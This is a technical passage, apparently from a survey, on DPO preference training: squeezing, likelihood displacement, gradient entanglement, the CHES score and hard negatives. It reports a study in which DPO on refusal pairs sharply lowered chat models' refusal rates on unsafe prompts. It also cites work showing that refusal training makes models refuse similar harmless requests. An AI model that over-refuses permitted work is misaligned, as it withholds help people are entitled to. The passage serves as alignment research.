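Degenerate rejects are extreme cases of improbable targets. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute unstable training in vision-language models to such easy negatives. The sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient should eventually make the effect of these negatives negligible, but the researchers argue that it shrinks too late. They point to pairs with $\sigma(m)$ between 0.8 and 0.99 (margins from about 1.4 to 4.6). The model has already made these rejects improbable, but the sigmoid factor is still between 0.2 and 0.01.

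They add a second weight, which multiplies the reject's log-ratio in the loss:

$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the reject's average log-probability per token under the current model, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which a reject counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharp the transition is. If the floor is −4 and $\tau$ is 1, gibberish averaging −9 gets a weight of 0.007, and a fluent near miss averaging −1 gets 0.95. Because the weight depends on the reject's current probability and not on its change since the start of training, gibberish has little influence from the first step. DPO's push on a reject then fades as the reject becomes improbable, as it already does in unlikelihood training.

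Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model with 72 billion parameters. On MMMU, a set of questions about images, supervised fine-tuning scored 71.8%, ordinary DPO 71.1% and their method 74.6%. On MMBench, the scores were 86.2%, 84.9% and 89.6%. Ordinary DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both. Their method also changes the supervised stage and takes most of its rejected responses from the model itself, but when they removed one component at a time, they found that most of the gain came from the new weight.

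Later work supports this general explanation. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that penalising rejected responses less strongly markedly reduces squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to the way updates against rejected responses grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply, and counters this with a method that favours flatter regions.

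### Reading a fall in probability

The size of the fall in a rejected response's probability is a poor guide to whether the model has identified what was wrong with it. If training halves the probability of every token in a 100-token piece of gibberish, the gibberish's log-probability falls by 69. If training also cuts the probability of `0` after `return max(` from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the other token probabilities in the zero-floor function unchanged, the function's log-probability falls by only 4.6, even though the model now makes the mistake at that point once in a thousand attempts instead of once in ten.

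DPO may lower the probability of a rejected response without making its error less likely, since a drop in any token's probability lowers that of the whole response. If the preferred summary is accurate and opens with "Researchers", while the rejected one gives a wrong date and opens with "The article", the model can make the rejected summary less probable just by avoiding its opening words. When the model does open with "The article", it may be as likely as before to give the wrong date.

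DPO can also lower the probability of text that nobody rejected. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, sequences of shuffled words quickly became less likely during DPO, although no training pair contained them, and so did rewordings of the good answers. Since nonsense, good answers and bad answers can all become less likely, a drop in a response's probability is weak evidence that the model has learned what is wrong with it.

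Differences between the drops in probability are more informative. Reworded rejected responses lost probability faster than reworded chosen responses, so the training affected more than the exact strings in the data. But a rewording can keep the topic and much of the phrasing as well as the fault, and any of these could explain why the effect spread. Ren and Sutherland found that supervised fine-tuning on one ChatGPT response affected other ChatGPT responses as if they were very similar, however much their meanings differed. Training on refusals is ambiguous in the same way. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that it made models more likely to refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them.

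A more direct test would give the model a rejected response up to the mistake and compare the probabilities of the mistaken and correct continuations before and after training. For the zero-floor function, the test would compare `0` with `xs` after `return max(`. Repeating it on the loop that starts with `best = 0` would show whether the change extends to the same mistake in other code. The test would measure only what the model tends to write, not whether it would label the finished function as wrong.

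## Why can rejecting a near miss also lower the good answer?

DPO often makes the chosen response less probable along with the rejected one, even though the chosen response is the preferred one in every training pair. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This is possible because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, which grows as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further than the chosen one's.

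A chosen response that starts to lose probability during training tends to keep losing it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO for four passes through a set of paired summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found that the average probability of chosen responses also falls on test pairs the model has never seen.

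The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the harm depends on which ones gain it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO usually improves a model's writing despite displacement, so much of the displacement is presumably benign.

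### Preferring No to Never

Razin and colleagues tested how little it takes to cause displacement by training models on one pair at a time. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned the models on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows how far the chosen token's probability fell during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

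| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another form of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other forms of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of Yes |
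| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other forms of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

The "other forms" differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. When the two tokens were opposites, the lost probability went to these forms, so even Llama's fall from 0.99 to 0.03 did no harm. When the two tokens were close in meaning, some of it went to words that meant something else. OLMo-1B, trained to prefer No to Never, became much more likely to answer Yes. The preference loss had improved, so No had become more likely relative to Never, but the model had almost stopped answering No.

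Rejecting a near miss can also lower the good answer's probability because of the matrix that turns the hidden embedding into logits. Each token has a row in this matrix, and its logit is the inner product of that row with the hidden embedding (multiply matching entries and add the results). DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's row minus the rejected token's row, which also raises the logit of any other token whose row points in that direction.

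Suppose the rows for No and Never differ in only one entry, which measures how affirmative a word is. Never has −2 there, No has −1 and Yes has 1. The chosen row minus the rejected row is then 1 in that entry and zero elsewhere. A step of size one in this direction changes the logit of Never by −2, No by −1 and Yes by +1. No rises relative to Never, as intended, but Yes rises relative to both. This example is greatly simplified, since real rows have thousands of entries, but they often encode meaning in roughly this way. Razin and colleagues proved that displacement gets worse as the rows of the chosen and rejected tokens become more alike.

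Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They proved that with single-token responses, DPO raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. But their proof holds the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the last layer, so it excludes the changes in the embedding that make the chosen response less likely.

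### Overlapping gradients

For longer responses, Yuan and colleagues trace displacement to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise it fastest, and let $g^-$ be the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

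$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size with DPO's weight. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ measures how much the gradients overlap. If it is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, the chosen response falls.

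For example, let $g^+ = (2, 1)$, $g^- = (3, 0)$ and $C = 1$. The squared lengths are 5 and 9, and the inner product is 6, so the chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −3. The gap between them grows by 2. Increasing the first entry would make both responses more likely, while increasing the second would help only the chosen one. The step $g^+ - g^- = (-1, 1)$ lowers the first entry and raises the second, so the model learns the difference between the two responses but loses some of what they have in common.

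The gap always grows, because its change is $C$ times the squared length of $g^+ - g^-$. The overlap can't exceed both squared lengths, so at worst the probabilities of both responses fall or both rise. Both rising would be a problem in safety training, which aims to make the rejected response rarer. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, which makes both probabilities fall.

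Overlap is common in ordinary data. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found a positive inner product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A positive value always holds back the chosen response's probability, but isn't enough to make it fall. Different pairs can also interfere with each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair, and the chosen response's probability rose while the rejected one's fell. After one step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses had fallen, which the researchers attributed partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

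### The text after the mistake

The two responses in a pair designed to isolate a subtle fault share much of their text. Suppose the chosen summary is "The bridge opened in 1932 and still carries trains", and the near miss is identical except that the year is 1923. If each year counts as one token, the two differ in exactly one token. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs like this in a simplified model.

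Before the date, the two responses have the same tokens in the same context, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the date, DPO raises 1932 and lowers 1923, as intended. After the date, the tokens are the same again but their contexts differ slightly, so the pushes no longer cancel. DPO's push on a token equals one minus its probability. If "trains" has a probability of 0.9 after the right date and 0.7 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3. If the network hardly distinguishes the two contexts, the net effect is a downward push of 0.2 on "trains", even though nothing is wrong with that word.

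This argument assumes that the shared words are more probable after the right token than after the wrong one, which seems plausible for a good model. It implies that a longer shared ending lowers the chosen response more. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label short posts as positive or negative. The chosen answer's probability rose with one-word answers, fell with "Positive sentiment" against "Negative sentiment", and fell further when "based on my judgement" was added to both. In these longest answers, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. But the overlap was not large enough for the two formulas above to predict a fall, so they are only a rough guide to what happens over many steps.

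The model may therefore have learned what was wrong even if the chosen response becomes less likely. For example, it may have learned the right date but become less likely to write the rest of the sentence. It would then do better at ranking the two summaries, even though it would write the good one less often.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes pairs that look similar to the model as noisy, with a weak or ambiguous preference. That fits some pairs, such as an example Yang and colleagues give from UltraFeedback, in which the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". The rejected answer has no real fault for the model to learn. The two dates in the bridge example are just as similar, but one is wrong.

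### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues devised a score to predict which pairs will cause displacement. For each response, add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts its tokens. Call the totals $H^+$ for the chosen response and $H^-$ for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is the inner product of the two totals minus the squared length of the chosen one:

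$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score is the entanglement formula for the chosen response with its sign reversed and with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means the chosen and rejected responses are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score simplifies a longer formula in which each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient. Most of these coefficients were positive, so Razin and colleagues set them all to one.

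To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The probability of the chosen responses fell sharply in the highest-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that it would.

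Shared words matter when two answers follow the same template, as in the GPT-2 experiment, but among ordinary pairs, edit distance is a poor guide to how similar the model's representations of the two responses are. The CHES score also depends on length. Nearly all the inner products between embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. Some of the highest-scoring pairs may therefore simply have long rejected responses. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides the score's first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length.

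### The refusal experiment

A striking case of catastrophic displacement comes from an attempt to make two chat models safer. The models already refused most unsafe requests, and Razin and colleagues tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and had a judge model label each response as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a general-purpose reward model picked the preferred one.

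DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered one refusal relative to another. As with No and Never, the probability went to the opposite of both, which here was compliance. Choosing the winner at random when both responses refused or both complied gave similar results, so the harm didn't depend on one refusal being better than the other.

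Three changes prevented the drop: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response to the loss, and training on human-labelled responses from a variety of models. Filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more than adding the fine-tuning term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

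High scores went mainly to pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter favoured pairs with one of each. The models could still learn to refuse rather than comply, but had much less chance to learn what makes one refusal better than another. This did little harm here, because the models didn't need to learn that difference. In a dataset meant to teach models about subtle faults, the same filter could remove the pairs that contain them.

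### Holding up the chosen response

Pal and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2024, a loss called DPO-Positive or DPOP. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\lambda \max\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cho and colleagues object that a model can still minimise this loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero and leaving the chosen response's probability unchanged. Roughly this happened for one of the four prompts in their toy problem, although in a real language model the chosen responses did become more likely.

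The fine-tuning term is a blunter way to keep the chosen response's probability from falling. Cho and colleagues calculate that, at common settings, it pushes that probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In their experiment, it drove the probability of the chosen responses towards one and moved the model far from the reference model.

The table compares both remedies with Cho and colleagues' bounded loss, which limits how much a model can gain by making a reject less probable. The first column comes from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It gives an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and the scores are corrected for length. Cho and colleagues measured the other columns on models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using IFEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics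 problems.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning term | 4.3 | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Pal and colleagues' DPOP | 4.5 | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded loss | not tested | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling doesn't reliably make a better model. On AlpacaEval 2, both of these remedies halved DPO's score. Pang and colleagues also tried filtering by CHES score, which gave 8.1 when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2 when they kept half. They got their best score, 14.4, by using DPO on most of the data and plain fine-tuning on the chosen response for the pairs with the closest ratings. This method ignores the rejected response where it is most like the chosen one.

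Both added terms refer only to the chosen response, so they contain no information about the fault. They can restore the probability of words like "still carries trains" that DPO lowered as a side effect. Anything the model learns about the date still comes from the DPO part of the loss.

### Easing off the rejected response

Several other losses weaken the push on the reject. Yang and colleagues multiply the reject's implicit reward by a number slightly below one. They prove that when the two gradients overlap, a step with this loss leaves the chosen response more probable than a DPO step would. It usually also leaves a smaller margin, so the model becomes somewhat worse at ranking the pair. For a single pair, the bounded loss at its default setting guarantees that the chosen response never falls below half its starting probability, provided that the loss goes down at every step. *Gradient-Gated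 DPO* (2026) weakens the push depending on how probable the two responses currently are. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* instead adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability constant, so that less of it can move to a third response.

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty meant to keep the model close to the reference. For each response, this penalty depends on $t$, the new probability divided by the old one, through the function $t \log t$, which is lowest when $t$ is about 0.37 rather than 1. This does no harm when the penalty covers all possible responses, because their probabilities must sum to one. But DPO's data covers only a couple of responses per prompt, and a penalty on those alone is smallest when each has dropped to about 37% of its old probability. They prove that a loss can prevent displacement only if its function is lowest at $t = 1$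 or above, but they don't prove that this condition is sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Chosen responses still became less probable, but by less, and only 4.2% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling in every later one. After one pass, the DPO model's summaries beat the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons, and SquaredPO's did in 50.8%. After four passes, DPO had dropped to 34.7%, while SquaredPO was at 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the decline, but three more passes through the rejected summaries brought no clear improvement. One reason may be that it runs out of loss to reduce early. Its implicit reward is $\beta \log t / t$, so with their $\beta$ of 0.01, a fall of 6 in the reject's log-probability gives a margin of about 24 if the chosen response stays put, which leaves practically no loss. The same fall gives a margin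 of 0.06 under DPO.

### Penalising a third response, or only the mistake

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses the name DPOP for an unrelated method. The method penalises a third response, generated by the reference model with greedy decoding, while the trained model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised a Llama model's score from 41.8 with DPO to 46.4, and a Gemma model's from 66.9 to 78.2. With an unlikelihood loss as the penalty, the Llama model scored 41.4, slightly worse than with DPO.

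Sun didn't measure the probability of the chosen responses, so the effect on displacement is unknown. The method could counteract the squeezing effect, which moves probability towards the model's most likely output. But nobody has checked whether the greedy response is bad. It may be correct, or almost the same as the chosen response. Penalising it could then lower the chosen response's probability too. The gains are large, but they don't come from any new information about what was wrong with the rejected response.

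Yuan and colleagues suggest two further designs. One scales the two gradients to equal length, so a small enough step never lowers the probability of the chosen response or raises that of the rejected one. The other learns a mask that selects a few important tokens in each response and contrasts only those. In the bridge example, it would ideally compare 1932 with 1923 and leave out the trains. This comes closest of all these remedies to helping a model learn the fault itself, though they offer it only as a candidate. The mask learns to pick the tokens that widen the margin most, and these may not contain the mistake. If rejected summaries usually opened with "The article", the mask could select those two words and leave out the date.

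## Do hard negatives teach finer distinctions?

Training on a rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one can lower the chosen one's probability, but it may also be the only way to teach a model about a subtle fault. If a model can separate every training pair by a crude difference, it reaches a low loss without learning anything finer. This argument predates DPO and comes from work on simpler classifiers.

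### Learning from noise

In 2010, Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model of some data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. If the classifier sees both in equal numbers, the correct log-odds that an item $x$ is real are

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{noise}}(x)}$$

The researchers choose the noise, so they know its probabilities and can use a perfect classifier to calculate those of the data, which gives them a complete model of the data.

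In practice, the classifier learns only the distinctions it needs to tell the data from the noise. If the data are English sentences and the noise is random characters, it can bring its loss close to zero by checking for common letter pairs. In theory, any noise that covers the data is enough, because random characters would eventually spell out a fluent sentence with a wrong date, and rejecting that sentence would require some knowledge of dates. But a given sentence of 50 characters turns up less than once in $10^{71}$ attempts. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommended noise that resembles the data.

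### What DPO's optimum leaves open

In DPO, the rejected responses play the part of the noise. Suppose chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the model with the lowest DPO loss is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

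For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $a$ is chosen over $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ over $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the margin equals the log of the ratio of the first frequency to the second. Each response's implicit reward is therefore $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, and solving for the model's probability gives the formula. The exponent greatly amplifies small imbalances. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling.

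Suppose the chosen response is always `return max(xs)` and the rejected response is always gibberish. The zero-floor function `return max(0, max(xs))` then appears in neither set, so the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones is zero divided by zero, and any value fits the data equally well. If the function appears among the rejected responses, the ratio is zero, and the optimal model gives it zero probability.

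Pan and colleagues also state that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that is absent from the data. That can't be true of a real network, where responses share parameters, and Ren and Sutherland saw many untrained responses lose probability. So training on gibberish pairs may well change how often a model writes the zero-floor function, but whether it writes the function more or less often depends on how the network generalises.

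Pan and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the quality of rejects often matters little, because two sets of rejects that differ only where chosen responses are rare should produce similar ratios. This argument holds in some cases. If a near miss makes up 0.1% of chosen responses, its ratio is 0.002 when it makes up half of the rejects and 0.01 when it makes up a tenth, and both are tiny. But if it makes up only 0.1% of the rejects, the ratio is 1 and DPO doesn't discourage it. Replacing near misses with gibberish makes them similarly rare among the rejects, so the argument doesn't cover that change.

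### Fluency and correctness

A simple example shows how a model might generalise from each kind of pair. Suppose it scores a response by a weighted sum of two features, fluency from 0 to 10 and correctness from 0 to 1, and both weights start at zero. A good response has features (10, 1), a near miss (10, 0) and gibberish (0, 0).

As in Cai and colleagues' simplified model, each training step moves the weights in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. When the rejected response is gibberish, that direction is (10, 1), so the weight on fluency is always ten times the weight on correctness. When the margin between the good response and gibberish reaches 5, the weights are about 0.495 and 0.05. The margin between a good response and a near miss is then only 0.05, so the model gives the good one a 51% chance of being better. When the rejected response is a near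 miss, the direction is (0, 1), so only the weight on correctness grows. When that weight reaches 5, the margin is 5 against both near misses and gibberish, since gibberish isn't correct either.

| Training pairs | Good over gibberish | Good over near miss | Near miss over gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, to a margin of 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| Near misses, to a margin of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
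| Near misses, same number of steps as gibberish | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |

Training on near misses takes about 101 times as many steps to reach a margin of 5 as training on gibberish, because the two responses differ much less. With equal training, it still produces a far larger margin on near misses than training on gibberish does, but a much smaller margin on gibberish. A model trained only on near misses learns nothing about fluency, so it rates a fluent wrong answer no higher than gibberish, as the last column shows.

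The example depends on strong assumptions. The network must already compute correctness as a separate feature, and near misses must match good responses in everything else. If every near miss contains the string `max(0,`, the model can learn to avoid the string. The scores are also linear, and the ratio of 10 to 1 is arbitrary, although it reflects that gibberish differs from good text in many more ways than a near miss does. A margin of 0.05 is still enough to put the good response first if nothing else differs, but a slight difference in length or style could reverse the order.

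### Negatives that make the shortcut fail

The near misses in this example make fluency useless as a clue, while other negatives make a clue misleading. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) worked with embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. They wanted closeness to indicate agreement. People who agree often use similar words, so similar wording predicts agreement fairly well in ordinary data.

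GPT-4o wrote two new versions of statements from online deliberations to separate wording from opinion. One version kept the wording but reversed the opinion, and the other kept the opinion but changed the wording. On real statements, the embedding model BGE-large placed the one a participant preferred closer in 59.2% of comparisons. On 875 of the artificial sets, it placed the agreeing version closer in only 6.3%. The best of the four models tested, sentence-T5-XL, fell from 65.2% on the real statements to 48.3% on the artificial sets.

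Blair and colleagues prove that training on hard negatives favours less reliance on wording. They write the similarity margin as $\Delta_B + \lambda \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_B$ comes from opinion, $\Delta_T$ comes from everything else and $\lambda$ is the weight on $\Delta_T$. If $\Delta_T$ favours the wrong text on average for any given opinions, the expected loss is lower for every $0 \le \lambda < 1$ than at $\lambda = 1$. This is because the loss is convex in $\lambda$ and already rising at $\lambda = 0$, so it keeps rising.

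Training on artificial examples also improved predictions of how real participants had voted across 11 datasets. This matters more than the gain on artificial examples because it shows that the models had not just learned GPT-4o's habits. In one example, though, the trained model scored the agreeing statement only slightly higher for similarity than the opposing one, at 0.81 and 0.79. The base model had scored them 0.82 and 0.87.

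### Older experiments

Researchers saw this pattern in language models before DPO existed. BERT's original training included next-sentence prediction, in which the model had to tell whether one passage followed another in a document or came from somewhere else. A random passage usually has a different topic, so the model could usually tell from topic alone. ALBERT, a smaller successor from 2019, replaced the random passage with a harder negative, two consecutive passages in the wrong order. In the ALBERT experiments, a model trained on the easy task scored 90.5% on it but only 52.0% on the hard one, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on the hard task scored 86.5% on it and 78.9% on the easy one. Roughly as the two-feature example predicts, only training on the hard task transferred well to the other task, though it worked less well there than training on the easy task directly.

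ELECTRA, from 2020, suggests that negatives can be too hard. A small model replaces some of the words in a passage, and a second model is trained to identify the replacements. A larger first model writes more plausible replacements, but the second model learned best when the first was between a quarter and half its size. The paper's tentative explanation is that stronger first models made the task too difficult.

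In training search engines, a further problem is that some hard negatives are actually good answers. Developers train a search engine to place a question close to passages that answer it. The hard negatives are passages that look relevant but that no annotator has marked as answers. The 2020 paper on the search system RocketQA reports that about 70% of such passages, when checked by hand, turned out to be answers or highly relevant. A method that is better at finding hard negatives will also pick out more good answers by mistake.

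### Mathematics and puzzles

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, compared rejects of different difficulty directly. They trained Mathstral, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K with three rounds of DPO, always using a correct solution as the chosen response. From easiest to hardest, the rejects were:

- a response to an unrelated prompt from UltraFeedback
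- a response to a different GSM8K problem
- a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 1
- a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 0.7

Temperature sets how random the sampling is, so wrong answers sampled at a lower temperature are closer to the model's most likely outputs. Accuracy on test problems rose with each increase in the difficulty of the negatives.

This is good evidence that plausible wrong answers work better than off-topic ones as rejected responses. It is weaker evidence that the model learned finer distinctions, because the harder rejected responses were also more probable under the model. Making a likely mistake less probable changes the model's answers directly, while doing the same to an off-topic reply mostly moves probability elsewhere. Even the last two kinds of rejected response differ in probability, though they came from the same model.

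Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from choosing better among answers the model could already produce. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mathematics and then ran DPO on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding rose from 76.8% to 79.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts was already 97.4% before DPO and rose to 98.3%.

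On general chat prompts, where a reward model picked the better and worse of the sampled responses, results improved as the sampling temperature fell to about 1 for a Mistral model and 0.9 for a small Gemma model. Below those temperatures, results stopped improving because the responses were so similar that the model could learn little from comparing them.

In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) used near misses as rejected responses for ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. They started with models already fine-tuned on correct solutions and ran DPO with altered solutions as the rejected responses. The alterations shifted the whole grid, thinned or filled in its shapes, smoothed it in blocks, or put wrong colours in a few scattered cells. Scores rose by an average of 2.48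 points across three models and six benchmarks.

That average uses the best kind of reject for each model and benchmark, so it overstates the gain from any single kind. Individually, the four kinds gained between 1.7 and 2.0 points on average. Much of this came from one small benchmark, without which the gains would be between 0.8 and 1.3 points. There was also no comparison with further fine-tuning on the correct grids alone, so some of the gain may not come from the rejects.

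On the original ARC benchmark, Yang, Li and Wang also tried a more sophisticated reject. They reversed one step in a program that solves the puzzle, which produced a tidy grid that follows a wrong rule. If models learn about the particular fault, such a grid should teach them more about rules than one with scattered specks. But both kinds of reject raised the three models' scores by the same amount, an average of 0.83 points.

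They did find that the models became better at ranking the correct grid above wrong ones, as well as at generating it. Their system generates several candidate grids and then uses the model's probabilities to select one. After DPO, it generated about 2.2 more correct candidates per benchmark, on average, and made about 2.4 more correct selections among candidates that it had also generated before DPO.

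### Chat data

Difficult pairs seem to do harm in chat data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeatedly split a dataset in half, ran DPO on one half and measured the loss on each pair in the other, calling a pair difficult if its loss was high. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty did not depend only on the particular run. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 27.1 for a Mistral model and from 18.2 to 24.9 for a Llama model.

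This result did not hold up well when Pang and colleagues tested the same method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-corrected score was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO, at 8.9 against 9.4 for Llama and 3.9 against 5.1 for Mistral. But Llama's uncorrected win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, which suggests that the model was mainly writing longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers.

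Pang and colleagues nevertheless agree that difficult pairs are bad for DPO, though they define difficulty as a small gap between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps narrowed. Their remedy is to use plain fine-tuning on the chosen response for the pairs with the smallest gaps. When they extended this from 7,387 pairs to 18,653, the score dropped from 14.4 to 6.5, below ordinary DPO. The rejected responses in the additional pairs may therefore have been useful. But too much fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's chosen responses may also be harmful, since models trained on those responses alone scored below 3.

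### Wrong labels

Mislabelled pairs are an obvious possible cause, because any model that has learned the right pattern will get them wrong, which makes them look difficult. They can also dominate training in the later stages of DPO. Suppose 5% of pairs have the wrong label, and the model has reached a margin of 5 on the others and −5 on these. Each mislabelled pair then has a weight of 0.993 and each correct one 0.007, so 5% of the data has 89% of the total weight. The effect was probably much weaker in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and counted a pair as learned at a margin of 0.4, where its weight is still 0.4.

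They tested for mislabelling by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. This test is not decisive, because if half of those labels were wrong, swapping all of them would still leave half wrong. In a better test, they swapped only the pairs where a separate reward model disagreed with the label. This raised Mistral's score from 15.1 to 15.4 and Llama's from 18.2 to 19.1, so mislabelling that a reward model can detect explains little of the harm.

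Their own examples suggest that it explains more. In one of the three most difficult pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response is just the correctly punctuated line, while the chosen response punctuates it and then adds a long description of the scenery. In another, the prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the chosen response gushes about passports and the World Cup while the rejected one is a plain "Yes." In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is concise and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. A model that learns from most of the data to avoid gushing will find the exceptions difficult, even though the differences between the responses are obvious.

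### Too hard for the model

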